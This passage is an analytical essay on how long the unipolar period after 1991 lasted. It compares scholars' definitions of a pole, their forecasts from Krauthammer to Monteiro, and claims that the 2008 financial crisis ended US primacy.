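# How long the unipolar period after 1991 lasted, and whether it has ended

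## What makes a world unipolar, and what would count as its end

For about four decades after the Second World War, the United States and the Soviet Union were far stronger militarily than any other state. In December 1991 the Soviet Union dissolved, and the United States became the world's only superpower. Scholars of international relations call a world with one such state unipolar. They disagreed from the start about how long the unipolar period would last, and they now disagree about whether it has ended. Some date the end to the financial crisis of 2008, some to Russia's wars in Georgia and Ukraine, and some to the growth of China. Others think it hasn't ended.

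People on opposite sides of this dispute often use much the same figures for national income and military spending. They disagree mostly about how strong a state has to be to count as a pole.

### Poles, resources and influence

A pole is a state strong enough to count among the leading powers, and polarity is the number of poles in a system: one in a unipolar system, two in a bipolar system, and three or more in a multipolar one. The standard account of what makes a state a pole comes from a 1979 book by the American theorist Kenneth Waltz. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth (2009), in *Unipolarity, State Behavior, and Systemic Consequences*, restate it as two conditions. A pole has an especially large share of the resources states use to achieve their goals, and it excels in every category of those resources, which are population and territory, natural resources, economic capacity, military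 might and competent institutions. If only one state meets both conditions, the system is unipolar and that state is the unipole.

Related terms are defined more loosely. Waltz reserved "great power" for the poles, so after 1945 only the United States and the Soviet Union qualified. Other lists are longer. Jennifer Lind, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, relies on one in *Back to Bipolarity* (2024) that also includes China, France, Germany and the United Kingdom for 1950 to 1990, a period that almost everyone calls bipolar. "Superpower", which William Fox coined in the 1940s, avoids this ambiguity. Hans Morgenthau, another theorist of the period, applied it to the United States and the Soviet Union because they had the strongest capabilities in the world and the next state in rank was so far behind.

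Theorists count poles because they expect the number to affect how states behave. Two superpowers watch each other constantly, and Barry Posen, a scholar of military strategy whom Lind quotes, calls the result "a system of chronic overreaction". A single superpower has no such rival, so the question becomes whether other states will balance against it, meaning arm or form alliances to check its power. Balance-of-power theory predicts that they will. The apparent absence of balancing after 1991 puzzled many scholars, while others thought they could see it beginning.

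Ikenberry and colleagues insist on distinguishing power resources, the economic, military and technological means at a state's disposal, from influence, the ability to make others do things. Unipolarity describes the distribution of power resources, while empire and hegemony, meaning leadership that others follow or obey, describe political relationships.

Nuno Monteiro, in *Unrest Assured* (2011), distinguished unipolarity from hegemony by how much the unipole controls other states. In a unipolar world, other states keep a good deal of freedom and pursue their own policies on matters they care about more than the unipole does. If the unipole grew strong enough to direct every other state's foreign policy, it would be a hegemon and the system would be a hierarchy. An empire goes further, since its subjects are not legally equal states.

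A unipole can therefore fail often. Ikenberry and colleagues suggest that it may be "simultaneously more capable and more constrained" than a superpower with a rival, because allies who no longer fear a common enemy have less reason to defer to it. A lost war or a defiant ally is thus weak evidence that unipolarity has ended. Public discussion has rarely separated a country's power from its success in using it. In *American Primacy in Perspective* (2002), Brooks and Wohlforth noted polls in which more than 40 percent of Americans called their country merely one of several leading powers, at a time when its power appeared to be growing. They argued that the standard had changed, since unipolarity had at first meant only that there was one pole, and commentators had come to expect more of it.

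Defining unipolarity strictly by resources has a drawback, though. People care about resources because they expect them to bring influence, and Ikenberry and colleagues accept that the two should generally go together. If the unipole kept its lead in resources but got its way less and less, the world would still be unipolar by definition, but the term would be of little use.

### Counting the poles

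The definition of a pole sets no numerical threshold. Ikenberry and colleagues instead ask whether one state's overall share of capabilities puts it "unambiguously in a class by itself", with a lead in every relevant category. Under this gap test, a second pole exists only when a challenger comes close to matching the leader.

In 2006 the world looked clearly unipolar. Among the seven major powers (the United States, China, Japan, Germany, Russia, France and Britain), the United States had 46 percent of total GDP and 66 percent of military spending. Japan had the next largest share of GDP at 15 percent, and China had 9 percent. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth made the same comparison with 2009 figures in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. The American share of GDP had fallen to 42 percent and China's had risen to 13 percent, but they still found the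 world unipolar. The gap test is designed to be insensitive to such shifts, since a leader can lose ground for years and still have no close rival. Brooks and Wohlforth (2023) reasoned similarly in *The Myth of Multipolarity*, granting that the United States had become less dominant over twenty years but still placing it "safely above China".

Joshua Shifrinson, replying to them in an essay on the Cato Institute's website, called near-parity a strange requirement. Shifrinson argues that great powers have never been measurably equal. They are states with enough resources, diplomatic reach and political skill to affect the calculations of other leading states in peacetime and to make a good showing against them in war. Austria-Hungary and imperial Japan counted as poles although both were far weaker than the strongest state of their day. On this view, a state above a certain threshold, sometimes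 a low one, is a pole however far ahead the leader is.

Shifrinson does not say how strong a challenger must be to count as a pole. Lind estimates this threshold from history, taking the states that scholars agree were great powers between 1820 and 1990 and measuring how strong they typically were relative to the leader of the time. Under this threshold test, a challenger becomes a pole once it is as strong, relative to the leader, as those great powers typically were. The median great power's GDP was only 27 percent of the leader's.

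Every list includes the Soviet Union. Lind puts its GDP at the peak at about 44 percent of the American figure. (Another passage in the same article gives 37 percent, which is also Lind's figure for Soviet GDP per person.) The Soviet Union easily qualifies as a pole under the threshold test. But if the gap test considers only the size of economies, the United States was already in a class by itself and the Cold War was a unipolar period, which hardly anyone would accept.

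Defenders of the gap test can reply that the Cold War system was not unipolar, because their definition requires a lead in every category and the United States had no such lead in military power. The Soviet Union spent 12 to 14 percent of its GDP on defence and, as Monteiro points out, had unquestioned conventional superiority on the Eurasian landmass in the early Cold War. But the same definition requires a pole to excel in every category, and it is hard to say that the Soviet Union excelled economically when its economy was less than half the size of the American one. Ikenberry and colleagues concede that the Cold War was never "perfectly" bipolar and that analysts used to debate whether the Soviet Union had the full set of capabilities. Read literally, their definition makes the United States a full pole and the Soviet Union only a partial one.

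The threshold test errs in the other direction, because a threshold low enough to include Austria-Hungary counts too many states as poles. If every great power on Lind's list were a pole, the Cold War would have had six. Lind avoids this by adding Morgenthau's condition that a superpower must also be well ahead of the next state down. Both camps therefore look for a gap in power, Brooks and Wohlforth between the first and second states and Lind between the second and third. This is a large part of why they can examine the same China and disagree about whether the world is still unipolar.

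The Soviet case supports Lind on one point. A pole cannot need rough equality with the leader, because then the Cold War would not count as bipolar. The case does not settle how far military strength can make up for a small economy, or economic strength for a weak military. The Soviet Union was economically weak and armed itself as heavily as it could, so it is only a partial guide to judging a rich challenger that spends little on its forces.

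Monteiro defined great powers by their military capability. In the definition that Lind quotes, a great power must be able to "engage unaided in sustained politico-military operations" in at least one important region outside its own, at a level similar to the strongest state. Monteiro uses the term "major powers" for states that can defend themselves against anyone but cannot project force in this way. These include every nuclear-armed country except the United States, since a nuclear arsenal makes a state very hard to conquer but is not enough to make it a pole.

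By this criterion the American lead was enormous. Monteiro noted in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* (2014) that eighteen countries operated ocean-going war fleets and that the American fleet was larger than the other seventeen combined. Britain, at the height of its naval power, had aimed only to match the next two combined. The criterion also has the merit of being fairly concrete, since a state meets it if it could fight a long campaign far from home without help. A challenger could overtake the American economy and dominate its own region without being able to do this.

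This test also has awkward cases. Much of the Soviet strength that Monteiro cites was on the Soviet Union's own continent, so whether it counts as reach "outside its own region" depends on how one draws the regions. Austria-Hungary would almost certainly fail the test. The phrase "a level similar to" the leader also reintroduces the gap test, but only for military operations abroad.

### When it began

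Charles Krauthammer, a newspaper columnist, declared the world unipolar in *The Unipolar Moment* (1990), while the Soviet Union still existed. The essay began as a lecture he gave in Washington on 18 September 1990. The conventional view was that the world would become multipolar, with Japan and Germany or a united Europe among the new poles. But when Iraq invaded Kuwait that August, the United States sent forces to the Persian Gulf at once, while Germany and Japan, Krauthammer wrote, had "generally hidden under the table". The Soviet Union still had some military, diplomatic and political power, but all of it was "in rapid decline". Krauthammer concluded that only the United States had the means to be decisive in any conflict it chose to enter, anywhere in the world.

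The Gulf War of early 1991 provided figures to support that judgement. Iraq had the world's fifth-largest army and more than 3,000 Soviet-designed tanks. American forces led the campaign that drove it out of Kuwait and lost 148 people in combat. Monteiro adds that American losses were no higher in engagements with larger Iraqi forces. The war did not change the number of poles, but it revealed a difference in capability that already existed.

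The start of unipolarity could also be dated to 1989. Monteiro places the end of the Cold War in the autumn of that year, when Moscow let its client states in Eastern Europe go their own way, and reports that most scholars do the same. Soviet policy changed in 1989, but the Soviet Union still had its army and nuclear arsenal. If poles consist of resources, the better date is December 1991, when the state that held those resources broke up.

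Even then, not everyone agreed that the world was unipolar. Waltz, whose definition of a pole the field had adopted, argued in *The Emerging Structure of International Politics* (1993) that bipolarity endured in an altered form because Russia could still take care of itself and no new great powers had yet emerged. He acknowledged in the same article that no other country still held the United States in check, which is most of what others meant by unipolarity.

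The choice of start date changes the length of the period by only about two years. If the period ended in September 2008, it lasted nearly nineteen years counting from November 1989, or just under seventeen counting from December 1991. The proposed end dates vary much more, from 2008 to some point still in the future. The start date matters more for consistency, because the same test should determine when the period ended. If it began in 1989 because the Soviet Union stopped competing, it should end when another state starts competing in earnest. If it began in 1991 because Soviet resources broke apart, it should end when another state has assembled comparable resources. Those two end dates could easily be ten years apart.

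### A year or a slide

Unipolarity had an unusually clear beginning because a pole ceased to exist. The rise of a new pole cannot be dated to a single day. Some scholars still name a year. Yan Xuetong, for example, a Chinese theorist whom Lind cites, published an article in 2020 whose title dates the start of a bipolar world to 2019. Ikenberry and colleagues are more cautious and expect that at times nobody will be able to determine the system's polarity. They give only approximate dates even for the earlier shift to bipolarity, which was marked by a world war. Scholars largely agree, they write, that there were four or more poles before 1945 and that only two were left "by 1950 or so".

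A challenger may pass the great-power threshold in total output years before it does so in military spending, and it may never acquire global reach. Dating the end of unipolarity by the challenger's behaviour is no easier. Monteiro holds that a system stops being unipolar as soon as competition emerges, but this leaves open how much competition is enough. Shifrinson treats any balancing as a sign that unipolarity is over, whereas Brooks and Wohlforth look for alliances and arms programmes that restrict what the United States can do. Any date for the end of unipolarity may therefore need to be a span of years, with a note of which measure changed when.

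How long a distribution of power lasts is also a different question from whether it is peaceful. Much of the confusion between the two comes from the word "stability". Waltz used it to mean both durability and peace in 1964 and durability alone in 1979, and in 1993 he called the earlier usage a mistake. In *The Stability of a Unipolar World* (1999), Wohlforth combined the two meanings again, arguing that unipolarity was durable and peaceful. Monteiro dropped the word and argued that unipolarity could last a long time and still produce plenty of war.

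The record up to 2011 supports Monteiro's argument. By Monteiro's count, the United States was at war for thirteen of the twenty-two years after 1989, with interstate wars over Kuwait and Kosovo and in Afghanistan and Iraq. Those two decades make up less than a tenth of American history but more than a quarter of the country's time at war. The United States did not fight another great power in any of the four wars. Monteiro expects such wars when one state has no equal, so another one would not by itself be a sign that the unipolar period has ended.

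## How long unipolarity was expected to last: the forecasts from 1990 on

Monteiro writes that until 1999 most scholars expected unipolarity to end soon, and he gives Krauthammer's "unipolar moment" as an example. Despite its title, Krauthammer's essay allowed for decades. He wrote that other great powers would draw level with the United States "in perhaps another generation or so", and that the moment would last "one decade, perhaps, rather than, say, three or four" if the country ran its economy into the ground. His main forecast was therefore between twenty-five and forty years.

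The warning was a reply to the theory of "imperial overstretch", associated with the historian Paul Kennedy, which holds that great powers decline because they take on more military commitments than their economies can support. Krauthammer thought American defence spending was too small to cause this. It was 5.4 percent of national output, little more than half the share of the early 1960s, and the government planned to cut it to 4 percent by 1995. The American share of world output was also about the same as it had been for most of the century. Krauthammer did see economic trouble, but he thought that if the United States lost its position, the causes would be domestic: low savings, poor schools, stagnant productivity, and voters who wanted a higher standard of living without paying for it.

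In *The Unipolar Moment Revisited*, Krauthammer (2002) recalled predicting that unipolarity would last "thirty or forty years". He wrote that this had seemed bold in 1990 but now seemed "rather modest". Japan's economy had declined, the Soviet Union had dissolved, and European governments had put their efforts into integration and welfare rather than armies. Only China had gained ground, and he thought it would need decades to mount a challenge. He now called the period an era instead of a moment, but he still thought its length would "be decided at home". Americans might tire of their role or hand it over to international institutions.

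### Why power should provoke balancing

In *The Emerging Structure of International Politics*, Waltz used balance-of-power theory to predict that other states, alone or together, would bring American power into balance. He named Japan, China, and Germany or a West European state as the likely new great powers. He came closest to giving a date when he wrote that the United States would remain the leading country "for some years to come".

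Waltz was more emphatic seven years later in *Structural Realism after the Cold War* (2000), where he called unipolarity "the least durable of international configurations" and gave two reasons. The first is that dominant powers weaken themselves by taking on too many tasks abroad, which is close to the overstretch theory that Krauthammer rejected. The second is that even if a dominant power shows restraint, weaker states cannot be sure it will last, so they arm or look for allies. Waltz's examples were the reactions of other states to Charles V, Louis XIV, Napoleon, Wilhelm II and Hitler.

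By 2000 the obvious objection to Waltz's forecast was that no state had done much to balance against the United States. Waltz replied that earlier great wars had left several great powers. The coalitions that defeated Napoleon and won the two world wars broke up after victory, and their former members could quickly form a new balance among themselves. The Cold War left only one great power, so other states would have to grow stronger before they could balance against it.

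Waltz thought this growth was well under way in Asia. China could keep growing at 7 to 9 percent a year for another decade or more, which would double its economy every eight to ten years. It could also reach nuclear parity easily, because he thought parity required only a force that could survive a first strike and retaliate. Japan was closer to great-power rank, with the world's second or third largest defence budget and the ability to build the most advanced weapons. Waltz expected it to acquire nuclear weapons once memories of the Second World War faded. A country with a great-power economy that chose not to become a great power would be "a structural anomaly", and such countries had become great powers "sooner or later, usually sooner". Europe had the population, wealth and technology to be a pole but lacked the organisation and the will.

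Waltz adapted most of the passage on China and Japan from his 1993 article. Japan had stagnated in the meantime, yet he still ranked it ahead of China.

Waltz set no deadline for his forecast. He wrote that keeping the world unipolar would exceed American resources "in the not very long run", and that from a historical perspective the new balance would arrive "in the blink of an eye". His theory covers the pressures on states but not how quickly governments respond to them, so he could use it to predict that a balance would form "but not to say how long it will take". This is a reasonable limit for a theory, but it means that no amount of delay can count as evidence against it. His claim about Japan is much easier to test.

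### Layne's deadline

Christopher Layne, another American realist, drew on the same theory and did give dates. *The Unipolar Illusion* (1993) predicted that unipolarity would give way to multipolarity between 2000 and 2010. In it, Layne criticized a Pentagon planning document, leaked to the *New York Times* in March 1992, that proposed to deter potential competitors from even aspiring to a larger regional or global role. Officials removed the wording from later drafts after an outcry, but Layne believed it reflected their views. If he was right about the dates, a strategy of preserving unipolarity could gain only a few years.

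Layne gave two reasons why new great powers rise. Economies grow at different rates, so the leader's relative position changes even if it makes no mistakes, and some states can gain the means to become great powers. States also have a strong incentive to build up their power when another state has too much of it, because they fear that state and no higher authority protects them.

His historical evidence was France from 1660 and Britain from 1860, both of which he described as unipolar powers. In each case, several new great powers emerged within about fifty years. This supports the claim that unipolarity ends, but it fits poorly with his dates, which gave the United States between nine and nineteen years from the Soviet collapse. By his precedents, the American period would last until about 2040.

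*From Preponderance to Offshore Balancing* (Layne 1997) gave roughly the same timetable. It argued that the United States could sustain a strategy of preponderance only "for perhaps another decade", because its relative power was declining and new great powers were rising. The forecast is about the strategy rather than the number of great powers, but it suggests that unipolarity would end around 2007.

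In *The Unipolar Illusion Revisited*, Layne (2006) gave up the prediction four years before his original range ended. "Obviously, these predictions were wrong," he wrote of his own forecast and Waltz's. He offered three explanations. Second-rank powers had reasons to align with the United States as well as to balance against it. Russia, China, Germany and Japan all had internal problems that held them back. And a state that already dominates is harder to balance against than one that is still rising.

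He still argued that unipolarity would cause new great powers to emerge, and that China's rise might gradually be fulfilling this prediction. He also thought that people were overlooking balancing because they looked only for arms races and alliances. China, for instance, was practising what he called economic prebalancing, which meant closing the economic and technological gap with the United States first and postponing an arms build-up that might provoke it. American allies were "leash-slipping", which meant building up forces so that they could act independently, even though they did not fear an American attack.

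Layne presents this as a correct analysis with the wrong timing, but only the point about internal problems is about timing. If major powers have good reasons to side with the leader, and an established leader is especially hard to oppose, the pressure to balance is weaker than the theory implied. Economic prebalancing is also hard to distinguish from ordinary development, because nearly every poor country wants to become richer, whether or not it plans to challenge anyone.

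### Huntington's interlude

In 1999, Samuel Huntington, a political scientist at Harvard, thought that unipolarity was already over. In *The Lonely Superpower* he called the new system "uni-multipolar" and expected it to last one or two decades before the world became fully multipolar.

He agreed that there was only one superpower, but he defined unipolarity more strictly. Brooks and Wohlforth quote his definition, in which a unipolar system has "one superpower, no significant major powers, and many minor powers", and the superpower can settle important international issues alone. In a uni-multipolar system, the superpower needs the help of some major powers to settle such issues, though it can still block what others want to do.

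Brooks and Wohlforth complained of this change of standard. By Huntington's definition, the world was probably not unipolar even in 1991. During the Gulf crisis, American cabinet secretaries toured the world asking allies to help pay for the deployment, which Krauthammer described with some embarrassment. Huntington's forecast is still useful because its second half, that a multipolar world would arrive, means much the same under anyone's definition.

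### Four more decades

The forecasts of a long unipolar period came close together in 1999, after a decade in which the expected rivals had mostly done badly. Just after NATO's air war over Kosovo, the Australian international relations scholar Coral Bell (1999) argued in *American Ascendancy and the Pretense of Concert* that the period would last "at least another four decades or so, and possibly a great deal longer", depending on the strategy that Washington chose.

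Bell reached this figure by asking how far each possible challenger had to go. A future pole would need a large territory and population, advanced technology, political cohesion, forces it could send abroad, and the ability to decide quickly in a crisis and attract other states to its side. Japan had only the technology and cohesion. Russia would need at least three or four decades to recover, if it recovered at all. Europe was the only feasible rival in that time, with two nuclear powers and an economy about as large as the American one. But a union of more than twenty states would be a confederation, and confederations are bad at making joint decisions in a crisis. In the Kosovo war, the United States had flown more than 70 percent of the sorties, and nearly all of them had relied on American surveillance.

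Most commentators regarded China as the most likely challenger. Bell agreed that China had the greatest potential but pointed to its loss-making state industries, weak banks, more than a hundred million unemployed, and oil imports that an enemy could cut off. Bell calculated that China would need about forty-five years, until 2044, to become the military equal of the United States. It had no chance of catching up with the current generation of American weapons or the next one, so its strategists were studying the generation after that, and each generation lasts at least fifteen years.

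The calculation assumes that a challenger has to match American forces everywhere. Bell noted that long before then, China might be able to stand up to the American fleet very close to its own coast. Whether that would make China a pole depends on how one defines the term.

Bell also thought that the Chinese Communist Party, if it wanted to survive, would avoid an arms race with the United States. It had learned from the Soviet Union, where the party lost power despite spending, by Bell's figure, as much as 20 percent of national output on the arms race. Bell therefore thought unipolarity would most likely give way to an alliance of a recovered Russia and a developed China, facing the United States, Europe and Japan. Washington could delay this by consulting other powers as though they were its equals and by bringing Russia into the Western camp, and unipolarity might then last as long as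 Rome's dominance had, rather than Britain's.

### Wohlforth's argument for durability

Wohlforth's article of the same year makes the most systematic case for a long unipolar period. He wrote that "for many decades" no state was likely to be able to challenge the United States in even one of the basic components of power. Unipolarity was already a decade old, he added, and "if Washington plays its cards right, it may last as long as bipolarity". Bipolarity lasted about forty-five years, so an equally long unipolar period would end in the mid-2030s.

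The argument begins with the size of the American lead and how many kinds of power it covered. Earlier leaders had usually been either great naval and commercial powers or great land powers. Britain in the early 1870s had 24 percent of the combined GDP of the six leading powers, but the United States had as much, and France and Russia both had larger forces and higher military spending than Britain. In the early Cold War, Soviet strength on land offset the American lead in other areas.

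By 2002 the United States led the world in military spending, economic size and research. Brooks and Wohlforth reported that year that it was about to spend more on defence than the next fifteen to twenty countries combined, for only 3.5 percent of its GDP. It spent three times as much on military research and development as the next six powers together. Its economy was twice the size of Japan's, the second largest, and its total research spending nearly equalled that of the next seven richest countries combined.

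In a chapter for *America Unrivaled*, edited by Ikenberry (2002), Wohlforth argued that balancing becomes "prohibitively costly" once the leading state's advantage passes a certain threshold. Up to that point, opposition grows with the leader's power, as Waltz's theory says, but beyond it opposition declines because it has no realistic chance and the leader can punish states that try. Wohlforth thought the United States had passed this threshold.

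States that are too weak to balance alone could in principle combine. But the members of an alliance have to agree on who leads and how to share the burden, and each would prefer the others to carry it. Meanwhile, the United States would be offering wavering members something better. Wohlforth therefore thought that a new pole could come only from the uneven growth of individual states or the merger of European countries into a single state, not from an alliance. On this view, Bell's alliance of Russia and China would not have made the world bipolar, however troublesome it became. Brooks and Wohlforth added that several coalitions in history have stopped a rising state from becoming dominant, but none has overthrown a state that was already dominant.

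Geography strengthens the argument, because the United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly neighbours on the others. An offshore power frightens other states less than the powers that provoked great coalitions, such as Napoleonic France, which were in the middle of a continent and specialised in seizing territory. The potential challengers to the United States, China, Russia, Japan and Germany, all have strong states near them. If one of them began arming heavily enough to rival the United States, it would threaten its neighbours long before it threatened Washington, and they would try to contain it first.

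The remaining danger to unipolarity was that another power would grow to match the United States, so the argument depended on a forecast of growth. The United States was both big and rich, while every potential challenger was one or the other. Brooks and Wohlforth estimated that big countries such as China and India would need "at least a generation" to become rich. Countries that were already rich had low birth rates and would not become big. The European Union could be both, but it was struggling to assemble a force of 60,000 for peacekeeping and similar tasks. China's own intelligence agency expected the country to have between just over a third and just over half of American capabilities by 2020.

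Brooks and Wohlforth cite that last estimate to show how long the American lead would last. Under the threshold test, it suggests nearly the opposite, because the whole range is above Lind's figure for a typical great power and its upper end exceeds the Soviet peak. The comparison is loose because the Chinese agency measured "comprehensive national power" rather than GDP, but a state with half the leader's capabilities would be a serious candidate for a second pole.

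Forecasts that assume the same growth rates can differ by about seventeen years, depending on how large a challenger's economy must be to end unipolarity. In 2006 China's GDP was about a fifth of America's. If a challenger starts from that share, it might grow at 8 percent a year, the middle of Waltz's range, while the leader grows at 3 percent. Its GDP would then reach 44 percent of the leader's, the Soviet level, in about seventeen years and equal the leader's in about thirty-four.

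In 2006 Layne attacked Wohlforth's argument about neighbours, writing that rivals had put aside their own quarrels when a state threatened to dominate the system. Britain joined with Russia against Napoleon, with France and Russia against imperial Germany, and with the Soviet Union against Hitler. These examples don't quite answer Wohlforth, since in all of them the common enemy was a land power that could invade its neighbours. Layne's stronger point was that the United States was not really offshore, because it kept forces in Europe, East Asia and the Persian Gulf. Waltz put the number at about 100,000 troops each in Western Europe and East Asia, so leaders in Beijing or Moscow could see American power as quite close.

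Most steps in Wohlforth's argument concern how other states react to American power. Oceans, coordination problems and wary neighbours make it hard to form a coalition and risky to start an arms race. But they do much less to stop a large country from growing richer over several decades and raising its military spending in proportion. His forecast therefore depends more on the expected pace of Chinese growth than on the theory of balancing that dominates the debate.

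Wohlforth also made the forecast conditional. He considered the main threat to unipolarity to be an American failure to stay involved in the world.

### Nuclear weapons and the leader's strategy

Fifteen years later, Monteiro gave no date for the end of unipolarity. He argued in *Theory of Unipolar Politics* that it can be durable in a nuclear world, but that whether it lasts depends on the unipole's strategy.

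He argues that a weaker state without nuclear weapons cannot be sure of surviving an attack, so it has to keep arming until it comes close to parity with the stronger state. If it has a nuclear force that can survive a first strike, it can make any attack on its homeland ruinous for the attacker, even if its army and navy are far inferior. Matching the leader's conventional forces would then cost a great deal and add little to its security.

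Waltz had drawn nearly the opposite conclusion from the same fact. He argued that nuclear weapons made it cheap for China to become a great power, while Monteiro argues that they make it unnecessary for China to go further and compete with the United States around the world. They disagree partly because Monteiro defines a great power more strictly, so a nuclear deterrent alone is not enough to qualify.

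A secure challenger may still turn its wealth into military power if the unipole tries to hold back its economy. A state that falls far enough behind economically may eventually struggle to keep its deterrent up to date, which would threaten its survival. Monteiro concludes that the United States can keep its military lead only if it stays engaged abroad and accommodates China's economic growth.

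This recommendation is uncomfortable because economic growth would also allow China to build forces with global reach. According to the theory, China will not want such forces as long as it is safe and prosperous. But states have other reasons to build strong forces, such as gaining status, protecting trade routes and pursuing territorial claims. China's nuclear deterrent keeps it from being conquered, for example, but does not give it control of Taiwan.

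Monteiro's condition also differs from the earlier ones. Krauthammer and Wohlforth worried that the United States would do too little abroad. Waltz thought it would do too much, and that trying to preserve its dominance was "the surest way to undermine it". Monteiro wants it to keep its military commitments but avoid economic containment, so he would consider an American campaign to slow China's growth a mistake. Someone who relied only on the size of the gap might think such a campaign would prolong unipolarity.

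### The forecasts as dates

Turning these forecasts into calendar years takes some interpretation. In the table, a generation is twenty-five to thirty years, and bipolarity lasts from 1945 to 1989 or 1991. Waltz's range is the least certain, because it depends on reading "the not very long run" as ten to twenty years from 2000, and he might have rejected any deadline. The forecasts also differ in what they predict. Krauthammer, Waltz, Layne and Huntington expected several great powers, while Bell expected two opposing camps. Wohlforth and Brooks mainly predicted how long the United States would go without a serious challenger.

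| Forecast | Expected end of unipolarity | What would refute it |
|---|---|---|
| Krauthammer, 1990 | 2015–2030, or about 2000 if the United States wrecked its economy | An equal power emerges before 2015 despite a sound American economy, or none has emerged by 2030 |
| Waltz, 1993 and 2000 | 2010–2020, on a loose reading | No new great power by 2020, or Japan keeps a great-power economy for decades without seeking the forces to match |
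| Layne, 1993 | 2000–2010 | The United States is still the only great power in 2010 |
| Layne, 1997 | Soon after 2007 | American preponderance continues well into the 2010s |
| Huntington, 1999 | Before 1999, with multipolarity following in 2009–2019 | The United States could still settle major issues alone in 1999, or the world is not multipolar by 2019 |
| Bell, 1999 | 2039 at the earliest, and about 2044 if China has to match American weapons | A state or alliance becomes a match for the United States before 2039 |
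| Wohlforth, 1999 | 2033–2037, if the United States stays involved abroad | A state catches up in a major element of power well before the 2030s, although the United States has stayed involved |
| Krauthammer, 2002 | After 2030 | A foreign challenger ends it sooner, although Americans still want the role |
| Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002 | 2027–2032 at the earliest | A global challenger emerges before 2027 |
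| Monteiro, 2014 | No date; it lasts while war is too costly and the United States accommodates China's growth | China competes for global military power even though the United States accommodates its growth, or does not compete even though the United States tries to contain it |

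## The financial crisis of 2008 as the end

Six years after withdrawing his prediction that unipolarity would end by 2010, Layne announced that it had ended, citing the financial crisis. American lenders had made mortgage loans to people who could not repay them, and banks around the world owned securities built from those loans. When house prices fell, the losses spread. The investment bank Lehman Brothers went bankrupt on 15 September 2008, the US government rescued much of the financial industry, and the world economy fell into its worst recession since the 1930s.

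In *This Time It's Real* (2012), Layne argued that the crisis drew attention to an existing shift of wealth and power from West to East, which had made China a great power. He argued that it also raised doubts about the finances on which American primacy rested. He concluded that the world was no longer unipolar and that the "Pax Americana", the era of American leadership since 1945, was ending fast. He thought events had vindicated Kennedy and the other scholars who predicted American decline in the 1980s, and he rejected Ikenberry's more hopeful view that the United States could preserve the order it had built by strengthening its institutions before its lead ran out.

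The financial half of the argument starts from the dollar's role as the main reserve currency, which other countries' central banks hold for emergencies. Because those banks buy American government bonds, the United States can borrow cheaply. Layne expected the debt to keep growing after the crisis until creditors feared that the government would let inflation erode it, and he doubted that the dollar would keep its position in the long run. To defend the currency, the government would have to raise taxes and interest rates or cut spending. Most federal money goes to defence and to benefits such as pensions and health care, so serious cuts would have to include military spending, and American commitments abroad would shrink as a result.

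The half about Asia does not depend on the crisis. China's GDP passed 27 percent of America's, Lind's figure for the median great power, in about 2008, but at the rate it was growing it would have done so within a year or two even without the crisis. If that is what ended unipolarity, the crisis was only the moment when people noticed. The year 2008 is a more convincing end date if the crisis also did lasting damage to American finances, which can be checked.

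### The declarations of 2008

Two of the best-known statements that American dominance was over came out before Lehman failed. Richard Haass, then president of the Council on Foreign Relations, announced the end of the unipolar moment in *The Age of Nonpolarity* (Haass, 2008), published in the May/June issue of *Foreign Affairs*. He thought that power was passing to dozens of actors, many of them not states, rather than to several great powers. He argued that states had lost their monopoly on power, and that the world only looked multipolar because China, the European Union, India, Japan, Russia and the United States still had 75 percent of world GDP and 80 percent of defence spending between them.

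Haass's claim is about influence more than resources. Militias, companies and television networks can frustrate a superpower without bringing any state closer to matching it. The world can therefore be both nonpolar in Haass's sense and unipolar.

In *The Post-American World* (2008), the journalist Fareed Zakaria described "the rise of the rest", the growth of many other economies. He thought power was moving away from the United States in industry, finance and culture, but he still saw a single superpower in military and political terms. In an essay in the same issue of *Foreign Affairs*, summarised in *Is America in Decline?* by Diana's Wednesday, he contrasted the United States with Britain a century earlier. He argued that bad economics had brought Britain down, whereas America's weakness was its politics, and that America could go on shaping the world if it overcame that weakness.

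The crash made such views much more common. Russia had fought a war with Georgia that August, and its president, Dmitri Medvedev, declared American global leadership over. Roger Altman, a former deputy secretary of the US Treasury, wrote in *The Great Crash* (2009) that historical forces and the crash together would "carry the world away from a unipolar system", whatever the new president, Barack Obama, did.

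The most official statement came in November 2008 in *Global Trends 2025* (2008), by the National Intelligence Council, which produces long-range analysis for the American intelligence agencies. Four years earlier, the council had projected continued American dominance to 2020, but it now wrote that by 2025 "the international system will be a global multipolar one", in which the United States would be one of several important actors, "albeit still the most powerful one". It expected the United States to keep a unique ability to project military power globally, though with less freedom to use it. It also forecast that by 2025 the dollar would decline from unparalleled reserve currency to "something of a first among equals", either suddenly after a crisis or gradually.

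Press coverage overstated the council's projections. KPBS (2008), a public broadcaster in San Diego, reported in a headline that the United States would not be the top world power by 2025, the opposite of what the council had written. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI, 2008) had referred in its press release to a "still-preeminent U.S." and added that the projections were not predictions.

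The council also gave the crisis a smaller part than later writers did. It said "recent financial volatility" might speed up existing trends, but it based its forecast on the trends themselves, chiefly the growth of China and India. It used "multipolar" loosely, counting clusters of nonstate actors among the poles. A country that remains the strongest and is the only one able to fight anywhere in the world could still pass the gap test for a unipole.

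The council was firmer in its next edition. ODNI (2012) announced that the "unipolar moment" was over and that no country would be a hegemonic power by 2030, although the United States would probably remain first among equals. This is not independent support for Layne's article, which had appeared earlier the same year. The new edition, as quoted by the Center for Public Integrity, described the Pax Americana as "the era of American ascendancy in international politics that began in 1945", and Layne's abstract has the same words. The council had also thanked Layne in 2008 for helping to organise discussions of its drafts. In the summer of 2009, Layne (2009), in *The Waning of U.S. Hegemony*, reviewed the council's 2008 edition alongside Zakaria's book and still treated the survival of unipolarity as an open question.

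Some defence analysts were unconvinced at the time. The Center for Strategic and Budgetary Assessments, a Washington think tank, pointed out that people who had predicted American decline by extending growth trends in a straight line had usually been wrong. It expected the United States to decline relative to other countries but remain the most powerful, and thought neither the council's 2004 forecast nor its 2008 one was likely to be right.

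### What Beijing concluded

The Chinese government had much more at stake than Western commentators if it misjudged the crisis, and there is some evidence that it changed its strategy in response. Doshi (2021) bases this case on Communist Party speeches and documents in *Great Changes Unseen in a Century*, an excerpt from a book on Chinese grand strategy.

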